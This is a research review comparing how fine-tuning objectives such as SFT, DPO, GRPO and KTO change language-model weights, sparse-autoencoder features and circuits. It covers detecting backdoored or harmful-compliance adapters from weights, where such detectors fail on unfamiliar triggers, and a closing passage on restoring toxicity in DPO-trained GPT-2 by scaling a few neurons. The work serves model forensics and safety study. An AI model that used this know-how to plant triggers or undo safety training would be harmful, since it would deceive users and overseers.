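An experiment with frozen weights is more convincing. When reinforcement learning could change only the principal half of the weights, the model departed from its starting behavior more slowly than when it could change only the other half. This shows that reinforcement learning makes progress more easily through the non-principal weights. To show that SFT differs, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with SFT at the same learning rate.

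### Low rank and high rank at once

Nikolich and colleagues found that DPO's updates had an effective rank of 24.5 out of a possible 32. *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B* (Basu, 2026) reports a stable rank of only about 3.6 out of a possible 128. Basu trained Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 2,000 preference pairs, and the stable rank barely changed with model size.

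Both can be true because stable rank depends mostly on the strongest directions, while effective rank gives much more weight to the many weak ones. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 31 singular values of 0.29 has a stable rank of 3.6 and an effective rank of about 30. The experiments also used different models, data, learning rates and adapted matrices, so the figures wouldn't be directly comparable even if they were converted to the same measure.

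Mukherjee and colleagues used a third measure, algebraic rank, which counts every nonzero singular value, however small. By this measure, DPO's updates to an 8-billion-parameter model had 99.8% of the maximum rank. Rounding would bring almost any update close to full rank, because it adds a small, irregular error to each entry.

A few directions can dominate a weight update even when it has nearly full rank. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and found that, in most weight matrices, the update's component along a single direction grew almost linearly during training. The paper used this trend to extrapolate later weights from earlier ones.

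Comparisons within each study show no consistent rank for DPO. Basu found that ordinary language-model training on the preferred answers gave the same low stable rank as DPO. Among the models that Qi and colleagues studied, three had a separate DPO stage after SFT:

| Model family | Stable rank of SFT update | Stable rank of DPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 10.7 | 24.0 |
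| OLMo 2 7B | 156.4 | 20.4 |

DPO had a higher rank than SFT in two families and a far lower rank in the third. The SFT ranks vary much more than the DPO ranks, so the SFT data and the length of training probably explain more of the difference than the loss does.

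## Can the training objective be identified from the weights alone?

Researchers who compare weight updates usually know how each model was trained, but a forensic investigator has to infer the training from a base model and a checkpoint tuned from it. A way to do this would help anyone who screens models on a public repository without access to the developer's data. If each objective left a fingerprint in the weights, a classifier could learn to recognize it.

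The investigator needs the base model because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a method for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger phrase sets off. The method found every backdoor in five PPO models when it was applied to the difference between the tuned and base weights. It worked perfectly on only two of the five when applied to the tuned weights alone, and did no better than chance on another.

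Weight updates reveal a good deal about what a model has learned. In *W2T* (2026), linear classifiers given an adapter's LoRA weights partly predicted attributes of its training data, such as facial features in photographs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. For each of three base models, a classifier using these 20 numbers caught all 50 backdoored test adapters and flagged none of the 50 clean ones. The test adapters had the same two types of trigger and drew on the same public datasets as the training adapters, so the result covers only the kinds of backdoor the classifier was trained on.

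These classifiers identify what a model learned, not the loss that taught it.

### Thirty-eight adapters from one model

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to identify the training objective, but mostly uses "objective" to mean which preference the training data inverted, not which loss training minimized.

Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance. Four of the adapters came from an earlier pilot. The rest fall into four categories:

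| Category | Adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | SFT on preferred answers, with varied seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO with the more harmful answer marked as preferred |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO with the less helpful answer marked as preferred |
| Steering | 10 | activation differences written into the LoRA matrices, without training |

For the query and value matrices in every layer, Paul measured the size of the update, the spread of its singular values, and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression classifier on 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest.

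The results are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve). An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an adapter with inverted preferences, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

The AUC was 1.00 in all six pairwise comparisons of the categories. The most informative comparison is between the two DPO categories, because they shared a loss, a seed and all training settings. The classifier relied mostly on directions, whose average coefficients were 10 times those for the spread of singular values and 30 times those for size. In a pilot with six adapters, size alone gave an AUC of 0.275, since it mainly reflected the number of training steps.

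The perfect score in the comparison of the two DPO categories is limited evidence because there were only five test adapters. Presumably three were of one kind and two of the other, in which case random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. An analysis of all the DPO adapters gives stronger evidence. The direction along which their updates varied most separated the two categories perfectly and was unrelated to training length.

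But the DPO adapters in each category shared a seed and 200 training examples and differed mainly in training length, from 50 to 2,000 steps, so they resemble snapshots of a single run. At eight examples per step, the longest runs went through the data about 80 times. The classifier may therefore have detected training on two particular sets of 200 examples. Testing it on adapters trained with different harmlessness pairs and new seeds would show whether it detects inverted harmlessness in general.

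The classifier also separated the healthy SFT adapters perfectly from both DPO categories. However, these groups differed in target behavior as well as loss, since SFT imitated the preferred answers while DPO favored the rejected ones. Either difference could explain the result.

Across 24 adapters, the classifier's scores correlated with how often the adapters complied with harmful requests (rank correlation 0.72), mostly because the scores separated healthy adapters from DPO ones. Adapters with inverted harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters and 15.3% for those with inverted helpfulness.

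### What an AUC of zero means

Paul then took a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steering adapters, where the AUC fell to 0.00. An AUC of 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards, with every altered adapter scoring below every healthy one. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 1, so an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1. However, an investigator who did not know to reverse the scores would trust the altered adapters most.

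Paul concludes that DPO and steering move the weights in opposite directions from the healthy average, but the reported comparison does not establish this. Paul describes the zero as every steering adapter scoring below every DPO adapter, which does not show how the steering adapters compare with healthy ones. Steering adapters that scored halfway between the healthy and DPO groups would give the same result.

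The steering adapters were also broken, and none produced coherent text at any strength Paul tried. One automatic safety judge labeled 99% of their outputs unsafe, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300, because the text was mostly repeated tokens. The failure shows that a classifier can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of update. Paul did not test a working alternative to DPO, such as KTO or ORPO, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle one.

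### Compliance and refusal under the same loss

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that weights reveal a target behavior. Its method, TRACE, scores how strongly an update resembles training to comply with harmful requests. Bao, Zhang and colleagues also call this behavior the objective, but they trained every model in their experiments with the SFT loss.

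TRACE needs reference models trained from the same base model. Bao and colleagues trained them on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary tasks such as math and coding. The average update for each kind is its prototype. Let $\mu_C$ be the compliance prototype and $\mu_N$ the midpoint between the other two. TRACE finds the mixture of $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ closest to an unknown update, without allowing negative amounts of either:

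$$(\hat\gamma_C,\hat\gamma_N)=\arg\min_{\gamma_C,\gamma_N\ge 0}\big\|\Delta W-\gamma_C\mu_C-\gamma_N\mu_N\big\|^2,\qquad s_H=\frac{\hat\gamma_C}{\hat\gamma_C+\hat\gamma_N}$$

The score $s_H$ is the compliance prototype's share of the mixture. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose updates have only three entries, the prototypes are $\mu_C=(3,1,0)$ and $\mu_N=(1,3,0)$, and the unknown update is $(2,\,1.2,\,0.9)$. The best fit is $0.6\mu_C+0.2\mu_N=(2,\,1.2,\,0)$, so the score is $0.6/(0.6+0.2)=0.75$. Both prototypes are zero in the third entry, so the 0.9 there doesn't affect the score. Doubling the update would double both coefficients and leave the score at 0.75.

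The score is not an estimate of the percentage of harmful examples. For Qwen3-14B, it averaged 0.10 after training with no compliance data and 0.85 after training on compliance data alone.

In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each base model ten times at each of 19 proportions of compliance data, from 0% to 100%, with ordinary tasks making up the rest. Within each base model, the rank correlation between the proportion and the score was 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 means identical orderings.

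More compliance data also means more harmful prompts, so the score might have tracked the prompts. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained matched pairs of models with the same prompts, ordinary examples, data order, seed and settings. The pairs differed only in the answers to the harmful prompts, which trained one model to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts grew, the score rose for the compliance models but stayed much lower and mostly fell for the refusal models. The average AUC for telling the two apart was 0.84 when 1% of the prompts were harmful, 0.998 at 5%, and 1.00 at 10% and above.

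The answers therefore caused the difference, but the answers may have differed in more than compliance. All the refusals came from eight fixed templates, so the compliance models probably also trained on more varied text. Refusals written for each prompt would be a harder test.

The result also held under new conditions. With the same reference models, TRACE separated compliance from refusal on a new set of prompts with an AUC of 0.9997. Changing the learning rate, training length or LoRA settings shifted the scores but barely changed their order. TRACE also worked when the reference models were trained with LoRA and the unknown models with full fine-tuning, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. In three of the four base models, the direction from non-harmful to harmful updates under LoRA had a cosine below 0.01 with the corresponding direction under full fine-tuning. Nearly perpendicular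 directions can therefore still share a component that identifies the target behavior.

TRACE failed on a behavior missing from its reference models. Bao and colleagues used SFT to train models that gave toxic answers only when a trigger word appeared. The AUC for detecting these models was 0.23, well below chance, and 0.00 when a quarter or more of the training examples contained the trigger. Adding a prototype built from 24 backdoored models raised the overall AUC to 0.72, but a prototype built from eight gave only about 0.35. An unfamiliar target behavior can therefore produce a misleading score even when the loss is the same.

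Bao and colleagues also tested a classifier, which they attribute to Paul, based on summary statistics of the updates. Its average AUC on the matched pairs was 0.68, compared with 0.99 for TRACE. This was only a partial test of Paul's classifier, because it used the same five statistics as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, from a single layer, and left out the directions on which Paul's classifier mostly relied. The gap still suggests that the direction of an update reveals more about the target behavior than the sizes of its singular values do.

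### Recognizing a dataset instead of a category

A classifier can also succeed by recognizing the dataset. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for one small model, using 18 datasets and two seeds per dataset. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane summarized each update with 48 numbers, mostly sizes and singular values.

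When the classifier had seen one adapter from each dataset, it matched the other adapter to its dataset every time. To test whether it recognized domains, Rane removed both adapters for one dataset, trained the classifier on the remaining 17 datasets, and had it predict the missing dataset's domain. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 20% for guessing. Because adapters from the same dataset are not independent, Rane resampled whole datasets to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95% interval ran from 19% to 64%. This interval includes the 20% expected from guessing, so the weights may contain no usable information about the domain of an unfamiliar dataset. Classifiers using activations or generated text did better, at 61% and 64%.

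An earlier pilot identified domains with 100% accuracy, but its test adapters came from datasets that the classifier had already seen. Rane shuffled the domain labels and found that the classifier was recognizing datasets rather than domains. A classifier that has memorized datasets can learn any label attached to them, even a meaningless one.

The training recipe can also cause classification errors. When Rane raised the LoRA rank from 16 to 64, the classifier labeled all five new adapters as medical, although only one was. Rane's 48 numbers leave out the directions of the updates, so a better set of measurements might generalize further.

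Losses are also hard to tell apart in work on model lineage, which uses weights to trace which models share an origin. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports distinct signatures for different training algorithms, but two DPO recipes had similarity scores to the base model of 0.957 and 0.992, and a form of SFT on high-reward answers fell between them at 0.961.

### An experiment that could identify the loss

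Bao and colleagues showed that an investigator can identify a target behavior from the weights, given the base model, the training method and suitable reference models. None of these studies shows that an investigator could identify the loss without knowing the data and recipe.

To test that, researchers would have to train models with every loss on every dataset. One version would use four losses (SFT on the preferred answers, DPO, IPO and KTO), 20 preference datasets, three learning rates and three seeds. That is 720 runs, slightly fewer than in the main TRACE experiment. All four losses should use the same three learning rates, because otherwise the size of the update could reveal the loss. Inverting the preferences in half of the datasets would vary the target behavior independently of the loss.

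The meaning of a high score would depend on which runs the researchers kept from the classifier:

| Kept for testing | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| New seeds only | The classifier recognizes familiar pairings of loss and dataset |
| One pairing of loss and dataset | It can separate the effect of the loss from that of the dataset |
| Whole datasets | It can identify the loss on unknown data |
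| Whole datasets and learning rates | It can also do so at an unknown learning rate |

Holding out a single pairing of dataset and loss can also help show whether the classifier is recognizing the dataset rather than the loss. Suppose it has seen one dataset with SFT, IPO and KTO, but never with DPO. If it relies on recognizing the dataset, it will label the DPO runs as one of those three losses and be wrong every time. Accuracy far below the 25% expected from guessing would therefore suggest that the dataset's effect is masking the loss's.

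The researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling datasets, as in Rane's study. The interval there was 45 points wide with 18 datasets, so even 20 could establish only a large effect. The researchers would also need a new classifier for each base model, because directions in one model's weights do not correspond to directions in another's. Repeating the whole experiment on a second base model would test whether the result holds there too.

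A similar design has worked on a larger scale with classifiers. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 neural networks with different datasets, architectures and optimization settings. They could then use other networks to infer much about the training set-up from a small set of consecutive weights. The differences to detect are much smaller between language models that share a pretrained starting point.

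DPO and IPO should be hard to tell apart after short runs, because their updates start in the same direction. SFT and its reward-weighted variant may be nearly impossible to tell apart, because Nikolich and colleagues got almost the same update from both. SFT and DPO look like the easiest pair, but only if the difference between them persists when the dataset changes and is larger than the kind of run-to-run noise that Chen and colleagues measured in activations.

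## Do different objectives change which features a model represents?

Comparisons of weights show how far and in which direction training moved a model's weights, but not which concepts were affected. Sparse dictionaries can help identify those concepts because researchers can look up the text that activates each feature. If DPO consistently weakened features that KTO left unchanged, for example, that would be a fingerprint at the level of concepts. Several studies report such differences, but most of them could also come from the data, the layer examined or the randomness of the dictionaries.

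### Six methods on three models

In the broadest comparison, from 2026, researchers applied each of PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO to the assistant versions of SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices for one pass through UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with ratings from an AI judge.

They then used linear probes to try to tell preferred from rejected answers at every layer of each model, with 10,000 pairs. They used SAEs to measure how strongly individual features fired, and crosscoders to compare each trained model's features with those of its starting model. The researchers gave each method a signature based on the results. The last three columns show the accuracy of the best probe in each model.

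| Method | Claimed internal change | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | keeps most features and adds useful new ones | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | recruits a few strong features | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | leaves features largely as they were | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | leaves features largely as they were | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
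| DPO | rotates shared features | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | weakens shared features | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO raised the accuracy in all three models. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3, so their signatures depend on the starting model. ORPO also weakened the feature that was most active on average in Qwen, but left the corresponding feature in SmolLM3 about as active as before. GRPO made that SmolLM3 feature more active at layer 19 and less active at layer 17.

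The researchers suggest that DPO and ORPO damage the encoding of preferences because they treat the probability gap between two answers as a classification signal. They contrast this with methods that improve the model iteratively, in which they include SimPO, PPO and GRPO. However, SimPO is an offline method like DPO, as Meng, Xia and Chen note in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*. If training on the gap between fixed answers caused the damage, SimPO should have caused it too.

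A simpler explanation for the SimPO and PPO results is that the training was too weak to change the model much. Their probe accuracies are within 0.3 points of the starting model's in every case. Measuring how much each method changed the weights would help distinguish a method that preserves features from one that has barely changed the model.

### What else could explain the signatures?

KTO's higher probe accuracy is the best candidate for a fingerprint in this comparison. It appears in all three models, and the learning rate doesn't explain the difference from DPO, because both methods used a rate of 0.0000005 and 32 examples per step. KTO normally needs a higher rate than DPO, so at the same rate KTO should have changed the models less, if anything.

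The data could explain the gap, though. Each method had its own version of UltraFeedback, and its probe examples came from that version, so the KTO and DPO probing tasks may have differed in difficulty.

The researchers report taking the activations for their probes at the last token of the prompt. The models process text from left to right, so activations at that point can't depend on the answer. The preferred and rejected answers to a prompt would give identical activations, and no probe could reliably beat 50%. Either the researchers read a later token, or the prompts themselves gave away the labels. The prompts could give away the labels in KTO's data, where answers are labeled one at a time and a prompt may appear with only a good answer or only a bad one. Running the KTO probe on the same examples with the model from before KTO training would show how much that training added to the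 accuracy.

The weakened features in ORPO's signature may be a symptom of general damage to the model. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the Llama model's benchmark score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training. A model that has lost most of its ability to answer well will probably have weaker features of many kinds. An ORPO run with a lower learning rate and an intact benchmark score would be a fairer test.

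The training settings differed in other ways too. GRPO's reward included a length penalty, PPO had a KL penalty and GRPO did not, and SimPO's prompts were limited to 128 tokens.

The SAE results mostly reflect depth. The researchers report that KTO and ORPO concentrate preferences in strong features, because the sum of feature strengths was about four times as high as for the other methods in Llama and Qwen. But they measured each model at its own best probe layer:

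| Method | Llama layer | Llama feature strength | Qwen layer | Qwen feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11 | 39.7 | 24 | 572.5 |
| SimPO | 11 | 38.8 | 21 | 310.8 |
| DPO | 13 | 47.5 | 22 | 362.0 |
| GRPO | 13 | 47.7 | 20 | 301.2 |
| KTO | 24 | 158.9 | 24 | 599.7 |
| ORPO | 25 | 169.7 | 22 | 396.8 |

In both models, feature strength increases in later layers, regardless of the method. At layer 24 of Qwen, KTO's total is only 5% above the starting model's, and ORPO's total at layer 22 is below it. Reconstruction error in Qwen also increases, from 0.16 at layer 20 to about 0.5 at layer 24. The choice of layer is uncertain too, since DPO's best layer in Qwen is 20 in the probe results and 22 in the SAE results. Measuring every method at the same few layers would remove this problem.

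The description of the SAEs also contains an error. It gives each SAE 4,096 features, but the researchers discuss features numbered 15132 in Llama, 6910 in Qwen and 10154 in SmolLM3. These numbers would fit a dictionary with eight features per dimension of the residual stream, the size given for the crosscoders. The SAEs may have been larger than stated, but then other reported settings may also be wrong. The stated training set of 200,000 tokens is tiny for either size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

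The crosscoders were also of poor quality. By the end of training, 94% to 97% of their features were dead, meaning they no longer fired. The researchers accepted a crosscoder design only if it explained more than 75% of the variance in both models, but the Llama crosscoders for KTO and ORPO explained only 71% and 69% of the variance in the starting model. The loss also included an L1 penalty, which is known to produce features that falsely appear specific to one model.

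In most runs, the researchers counted a feature as specific to the trained model if its ratio was above 0.5. If this ratio works like the norm ratio that Minder and colleagues use, a feature almost equally strong in both models could count as specific to the trained one. Minder and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. The threshold for ORPO on Llama was 0.78, so its counts are not comparable with those of the other methods.

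The researchers also didn't measure how much the results vary between preference training runs. With 10,000 pairs, a drop of 4 points in probe accuracy is much larger than sampling error, but it could still reflect variation between runs, because the tables give only one trained model per method and starting model. The SAE training curves use three seeds, but these only show the variation from fitting the SAE. The researchers also ran no ablations or activation patching, so the results don't show that any of these features affect the models' answers.

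In all three model families, the feature with the highest average activation was the same in the starting model and after training with each of the six methods, which is some evidence that the resulting models represent similar features.

### Gemma before and after SimPO

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger crosscoder to compare two published models, Gemma-2-9b-it (Google's assistant version of Gemma 2) and the same model after further training with SimPO. The crosscoder had 114,688 features and was trained on 200 million tokens of web text and chat logs. False model-specific features are a smaller concern here because the crosscoder used BatchTopK and the researchers checked features with Latent Scaling.

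In the direct comparison, no feature belonged to only one of the two models. All norm ratios were between 0.1 and 0.9, and most were between 0.3 and 0.6. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO makes only narrow adjustments to an instruction-tuned model. But Kassem and colleagues' experiments showed that a crosscoder can miss small changes, so the result doesn't prove that SimPO added or removed no features.

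Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each assistant with Gemma's base model. They found 113 features specific to the original assistant and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus read the documents that most strongly activated each feature, described what they had in common, and then sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. In an appendix, Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis for a DPO version of the same assistant.

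They report each class as a share of the model's features. The shares correspond to whole numbers of features out of 112 for the original assistant, 89 for SimPO and 109 for DPO, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

| Class | Original | SimPO | DPO | Change in share, SimPO | Change in share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | 6 | +43.8% | −12% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | 16 | +32.8% | −9% |
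| Information processing | 19 | 16 | 16 | +6.0% | −13% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | 14 | +4.9% | +20% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | 20 | −13.5% | +28% |
| Specialized, such as code | 32 | 21 | 28 | −17.4% | −10% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | 9 | −28.1% | +32% |

SimPO and DPO appear to move five of the seven classes in opposite directions. Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO strengthens safety and multilingual skills, while DPO improves quality control and interaction but somewhat weakens safety.

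The counts are too small to support this. The 32.8% gain in safety's share comes from one extra feature, 19 instead of 18, in a smaller total. If features were independent draws, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in three. The safety gap between SimPO and DPO, a more relevant comparison for objectives, would occur about one time in five. The largest percentage changes are in single categories with few features. Template following's share rose by 151.7% when its count went from two to four, and hallucination detection's fell by 68.5% when its count went from four to one. A category's share can also rise while its count falls, as when information processing gained 6.0% under SimPO despite losing three features.

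The direct comparison is further evidence that these gains and losses are not real. If SimPO had removed three hallucination features from the original assistant, some of them should have appeared in that crosscoder as features that only the original has, but none did. More likely, the two crosscoders trained separately against the base model learned somewhat different sets of features.

Boughorbel and colleagues also connect the categories to ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. SimPO raised the overall rating by 20 points, or 15 after a correction for style. The math rating rose by 10 points without the correction but fell by 12 with it, and the fall fits the loss of specialized features. But Meng and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, rose from 87.4% to 88.0%. Ratings for Japanese and Korean fell even though the number of multilingual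 features rose from four to five. With 30 categories and many ratings, some changes in features will match changes in ratings whether or not one caused the other.

### How much do labels and counts reveal?

Even with larger counts, the result would depend on the labels. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b, with descriptions written by three language models. There is no correct description to check such labels against, and different models often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature. Kim and colleagues distinguish descriptions that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, from those that miss the topic or tone. Some features have no coherent meaning, so any label for them is wrong.

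A crosscoder can also split one concept arbitrarily between two features. This is especially a problem for Boughorbel and colleagues, because their results are feature counts. If one crosscoder has a single feature for jailbreak attempts and another has two, the second model appears to have more safety features even though nothing in the model has changed.

The choice of examples also matters. Kim and colleagues sampled text from four levels of activation, while Claude 3 Opus was given only the documents that activated a feature most strongly. A feature that activates most strongly on requests for weapons may also activate weakly on many other kinds of text. The categories also came from the SimPO model's features, so they may have fit the original assistant's features less well.

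A label such as "hallucination detection" also suggests what the model does with the feature, but it describes only the text that activates it. The paper *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automatic labels as hypotheses. Researchers can test a label by adding the feature to the model's activations and checking whether the model's answers change in the way the label suggests, as they did in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Boughorbel and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what causes differences in performance.

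The SAE dictionary also adds noise, since SAEs trained with different seeds can share only a minority of their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than older types do.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports more hopeful results from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and mattered much less for predicting the next token. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether the feature was stable.

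Some features are therefore reliable enough to compare across models, but researchers have to identify them first. For the Gemma models, they would need to train several crosscoders on each pair with different seeds and count only the features that recur. Comparing two crosscoders trained on the same pair would also show how much the seven classes vary when the objective stays the same. Researchers could instead compare groups of features, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together fill much the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

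### Formatting features under reinforcement learning

Using one dictionary for all the models avoids having to match features between dictionaries. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations pooled from a starting model and all its later checkpoints. Chen and colleagues found that a dictionary trained only on a base model can miss what training changed. Pooling reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since this SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained.

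In the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints. They measured a feature's drift as the change in its average activation at the last token of the prompt:

$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

Here $\bar a_f(0)$ and $\bar a_f(T)$ are the averages in the starting model and at the final checkpoint. Only about ten of the 12,288 features in layer 27, the deepest they examined, changed substantially. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a reasoning step and the symbols that mark off formulas. Those that grew weaker respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. Drift was also larger in late layers, with the largest drift rising from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 in separate SAEs for each layer.

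To test whether the stronger features affect answers, Du and colleagues added their directions to the starting model's activations without training it:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Starting model with added directions | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

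Adding the directions reproduced the effect of training, within wide error margins, while adding random directions did not. Most of the measured improvement was in formatting, because the starting model often found the right answer but left out the tag that the grader checked for.

This is good evidence about what the training changed, but not about whether the choice of objective caused the change. The reward required the answer to be both correct and inside the tag, so formatting was part of the target behavior. SFT on correctly tagged solutions might well have strengthened the same features. Du and colleagues didn't train any SFT or DPO models, so their results can't show whether it would.

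After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had gained in that test. These features stay active throughout the trained model's answer but fade during the starting model's.

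About 86% of the total strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features, and changes related to reasoning came later. A short run with one objective and a long run with another could therefore appear to affect different kinds of features only because they differ in length.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern of stronger formatting and weaker content in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, although the causal tests gave clear results only in the smallest. The pattern also held across five types of SAE. The sparse types found related directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.30 compared with 0.05 by chance, but these did not match the directions from the two dense types. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the identity of any single feature.

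They also compared GRPO, a stronger version of GRPO, and two simpler reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The rank correlation between two algorithms' feature drifts, measured over all features, averaged 0.42 and was positive for every pair. GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in the features they weakened (0.61) than in the features they strengthened (0.28).

A correlation of 0.42 could mean that the algorithms change features in partly different ways, or it could be what two GRPO runs with different seeds would give. Repeated runs of each algorithm would show which. The similarity also may not come from reinforcement learning. When Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the starting model's prompt, the resulting shift in features had a correlation of 0.46 with the drift from reinforcement learning, even though the weights had not changed. Much of the shared pattern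 may be what the model's activations look like when it is about to write a well-formatted solution.

Which features training weakens also depends on the flaws in the starting model's output. In a math model without instruction tuning, reinforcement learning suppressed features for garbled characters, stray Chinese text and long runs of line breaks. In the instruction-tuned model, it suppressed features for wordy connecting phrases and heavy formatting marks.

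Studies that do include SFT have found differences from reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate the loss. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that models trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning share most features with their base model and differ in the few that are model-specific. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks the effective rank of activations through the three training stages of Tülu 3.1, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning but not during SFT or DPO. But reinforcement learning came last and rewarded answers that could be checked automatically, and either could explain the fall.

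## Do different objectives build different circuits or adjust existing ones?

Features show which concepts a model represents, but not which parts of the network turn them into an answer. A circuit is the set of attention heads, MLP neurons and connections that carries out a particular behavior. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads or neurons, so a "new" circuit is one that uses existing components that previously played no part in the behavior. Adjusting a circuit means making the model use it more, less or in different situations. SFT and DPO would leave different fingerprints if SFT usually brought in new components and DPO only adjusted existing circuits.

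### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An influential early account comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small base model, and concentrated on its MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The more closely the residual stream $x$ aligns with $k_i$, the larger the activation $m_i$, and the more of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream.

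Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of them in the last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99. But the toxic neurons fired less, because many small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from their keys.

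Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. In GPT-2, these neurons have slightly negative activations, so moving a neuron's value vector in one direction pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose 3,000 neurons have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.01 in the same direction. Together, these changes move the residual stream 3 units in the opposite direction, although no single vector has changed much.

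Because the toxic vectors were still in place, Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behavior by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original value, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

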